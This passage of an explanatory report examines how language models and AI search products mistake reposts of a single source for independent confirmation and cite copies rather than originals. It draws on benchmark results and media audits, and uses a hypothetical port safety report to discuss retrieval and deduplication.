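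Across 100 such cases, seven models presented the claim as established between 29 and 96 per cent of the time. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) did so at most 5 per cent of the time. Those five accepted between 79 and 100 per cent of similar claims that rested on independent records, so caution alone doesn't explain their low rates.

The weak wording of the original post could have caused the low rates. To rule this out, Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and varied only two links, so that the pages depended on either one origin or two. The table shows how many of 100 claims each model labelled as established.

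| Model | One shared origin | Two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Only the first three clearly used the links. Sonnet and Haiku had done well on the original cases because they detected that the first source sounded unreliable. The port agency's summary doesn't, so the same check wouldn't help them identify five reposts as one source.

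Some models also mistook second-hand reports for first-hand ones. In a separate test, a witness told a second person what had happened, that person told a third, and so on for up to six steps. Five of the twelve models described later reports in the chain as first-hand testimony. GPT-4o-mini did so for 41 of 60 relayed reports even when the team had listed who told whom.

As in the tests of reliability, recognizing weak claims was easier than using that knowledge in an answer. GPT-4o identified 97 of the 100 weak cases when asked directly, but when it wrote a briefing and then answered from the briefing alone, it called 76 of the claims established. Attaching its own verdict to the briefing reduced this to three. When Claude Opus supplied the verdicts, four cheaper models accepted none of the weak claims and all 96 of the well-supported ones. However, the cheaper models followed wrong verdicts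 as readily as correct ones.

The remedy depends on knowing who copied whom. The pages in this test always showed this, but people who repost a report often don't link to the original. Software would then have to infer the copying from similar wording and publication dates, and either can mislead.

### What search products cite

In tests of real products, unlike in the laboratory experiments, the product also chooses the pages. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools in early 2025, as reported in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and URL. They chose excerpts that, when searched on Google, returned the original article in the first three results.

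The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries, ranging from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. Some found the right article but cited a copy on another site. Perplexity Pro cited licensed copies of Texas Tribune articles on other sites in three out of ten cases, although Perplexity had a partnership with the Tribune. The free version of Perplexity cited an unofficial copy. ChatGPT cited Yahoo News's copy of a USA Today article, even though USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler.

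These examples show that the tools sometimes cite copies even when the original is easy to find, but Columbia Journalism Review gives no overall rate. The researchers ran each query once and acknowledge that few people use the tools this way. Their test measured whether a tool could identify an article, not whether it reported the contents correctly.

The closest recent counterpart is a 2026 audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, which asked four models about 140 Canadian news articles with web search switched on. Fifty-two per cent of the answers linked to at least one Canadian site, and 28 per cent named a Canadian source in the text. The share that linked to the original publisher may be lower than 52 per cent, since a Canadian site can host another outlet's article. But search did improve attribution, since without it 92 per cent of the answers that showed knowledge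 of a story named no source.

The EBU and BBC have measured errors more generally. Their October 2025 study of four assistants found a significant problem in 45 per cent of answers about the news, most often with the sourcing. On questions about the BBC's own journalism, the share fell from 51 per cent in an earlier test to 37 per cent. The accompanying guide for developers lists wrong attribution of syndicated content as a separate type of error.

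Readers may follow a correct link and still learn little about who is behind the page. NewsGuard checked 168 answers about US elections from seven chatbots in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2 per cent cited at least one site that looks like a local newspaper but has political ties. Only one answer mentioned that a cited site was partisan. NewsGuard sells source ratings, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the count is simple to check.

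Chatbots can still be an improvement on a list of search results. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots challenged the false claims more often. However, these claims were well publicised and other outlets had already contradicted them, which is rarely true of a misread accident statistic.

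### Searching for the port report

Suppose a user asks how much safer the cranes have become, and the search finds the official PDF and five reposts of the agency's summary. All six give 40 per cent, so the model will almost certainly repeat that figure, which is what the agency reported. But many models would also present the reposts as confirmation. In *LaunderBench*, the six models most prone to this appealed to agreement between sources in 79 per cent of the answers where they called a weak claim established.

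Whether the answer includes the caveat depends first on which parts of the PDF the software gives the model. Many systems can't fit a 200-page report into the prompt, so they select the passages closest to the question. Naphade, for example, used one paragraph from each page. For a question about how much safer the cranes are, that paragraph would probably come from the summary. The model would then receive the same finding six times and nothing from the annex, even though the search had found the right document.

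The result could be worse if the five reposts came from the consultation draft, which gives 25 per cent. The experiments on repeated text suggest that many models would give the reposts' figure, since two copies were enough to outweigh a government source. A strong reasoning model might notice the word "draft" or compare the dates, if the reposts still show them. Models may also fail to mention that the sources disagree. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Mini web pages that disagreed on contentious questions. For about 51 per cent of the claims in its answers, one page supported the claim and another contradicted it. Asking for a balanced answer reduced this share only to 50 per cent.

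Removing duplicates before the model answers would help most in this second case. The five reposts of the draft would become one, leaving the model to choose between one repost and an official report. Models tend to prefer the official source when each appears once, though sometimes only slightly. In the small Gemma model, the preference for a government over a social media user was 3.4 points before the extra training, while repeating the user's text shifted the model by 33.2 points.

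As with training data, matching whole documents would merge the five reposts but not the much longer PDF, and keeping one matching passage at random would usually discard the agency's own. Schuster and colleagues warn against removing duplicates without considering their source.

A better method would keep the issuer's text and record that five other pages repeat it. The model could then answer that the figure has been widely republished but comes from a single investigation. Jiao and colleagues found that their original labels could not describe one genuine source repeated by other pages, so they added a count of independent sources, which would be one for the port report.

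When all six pages agree, removing the copies wouldn't change the figure in the answer or add the caveat, but it would free five places in the prompt. The software could fill them with other parts of the PDF, including the annex, or with an insurer's separate count of crane accidents. To find the annex, the software would have to run a second search inside the report for the limits of the finding, because the user's question doesn't mention them.
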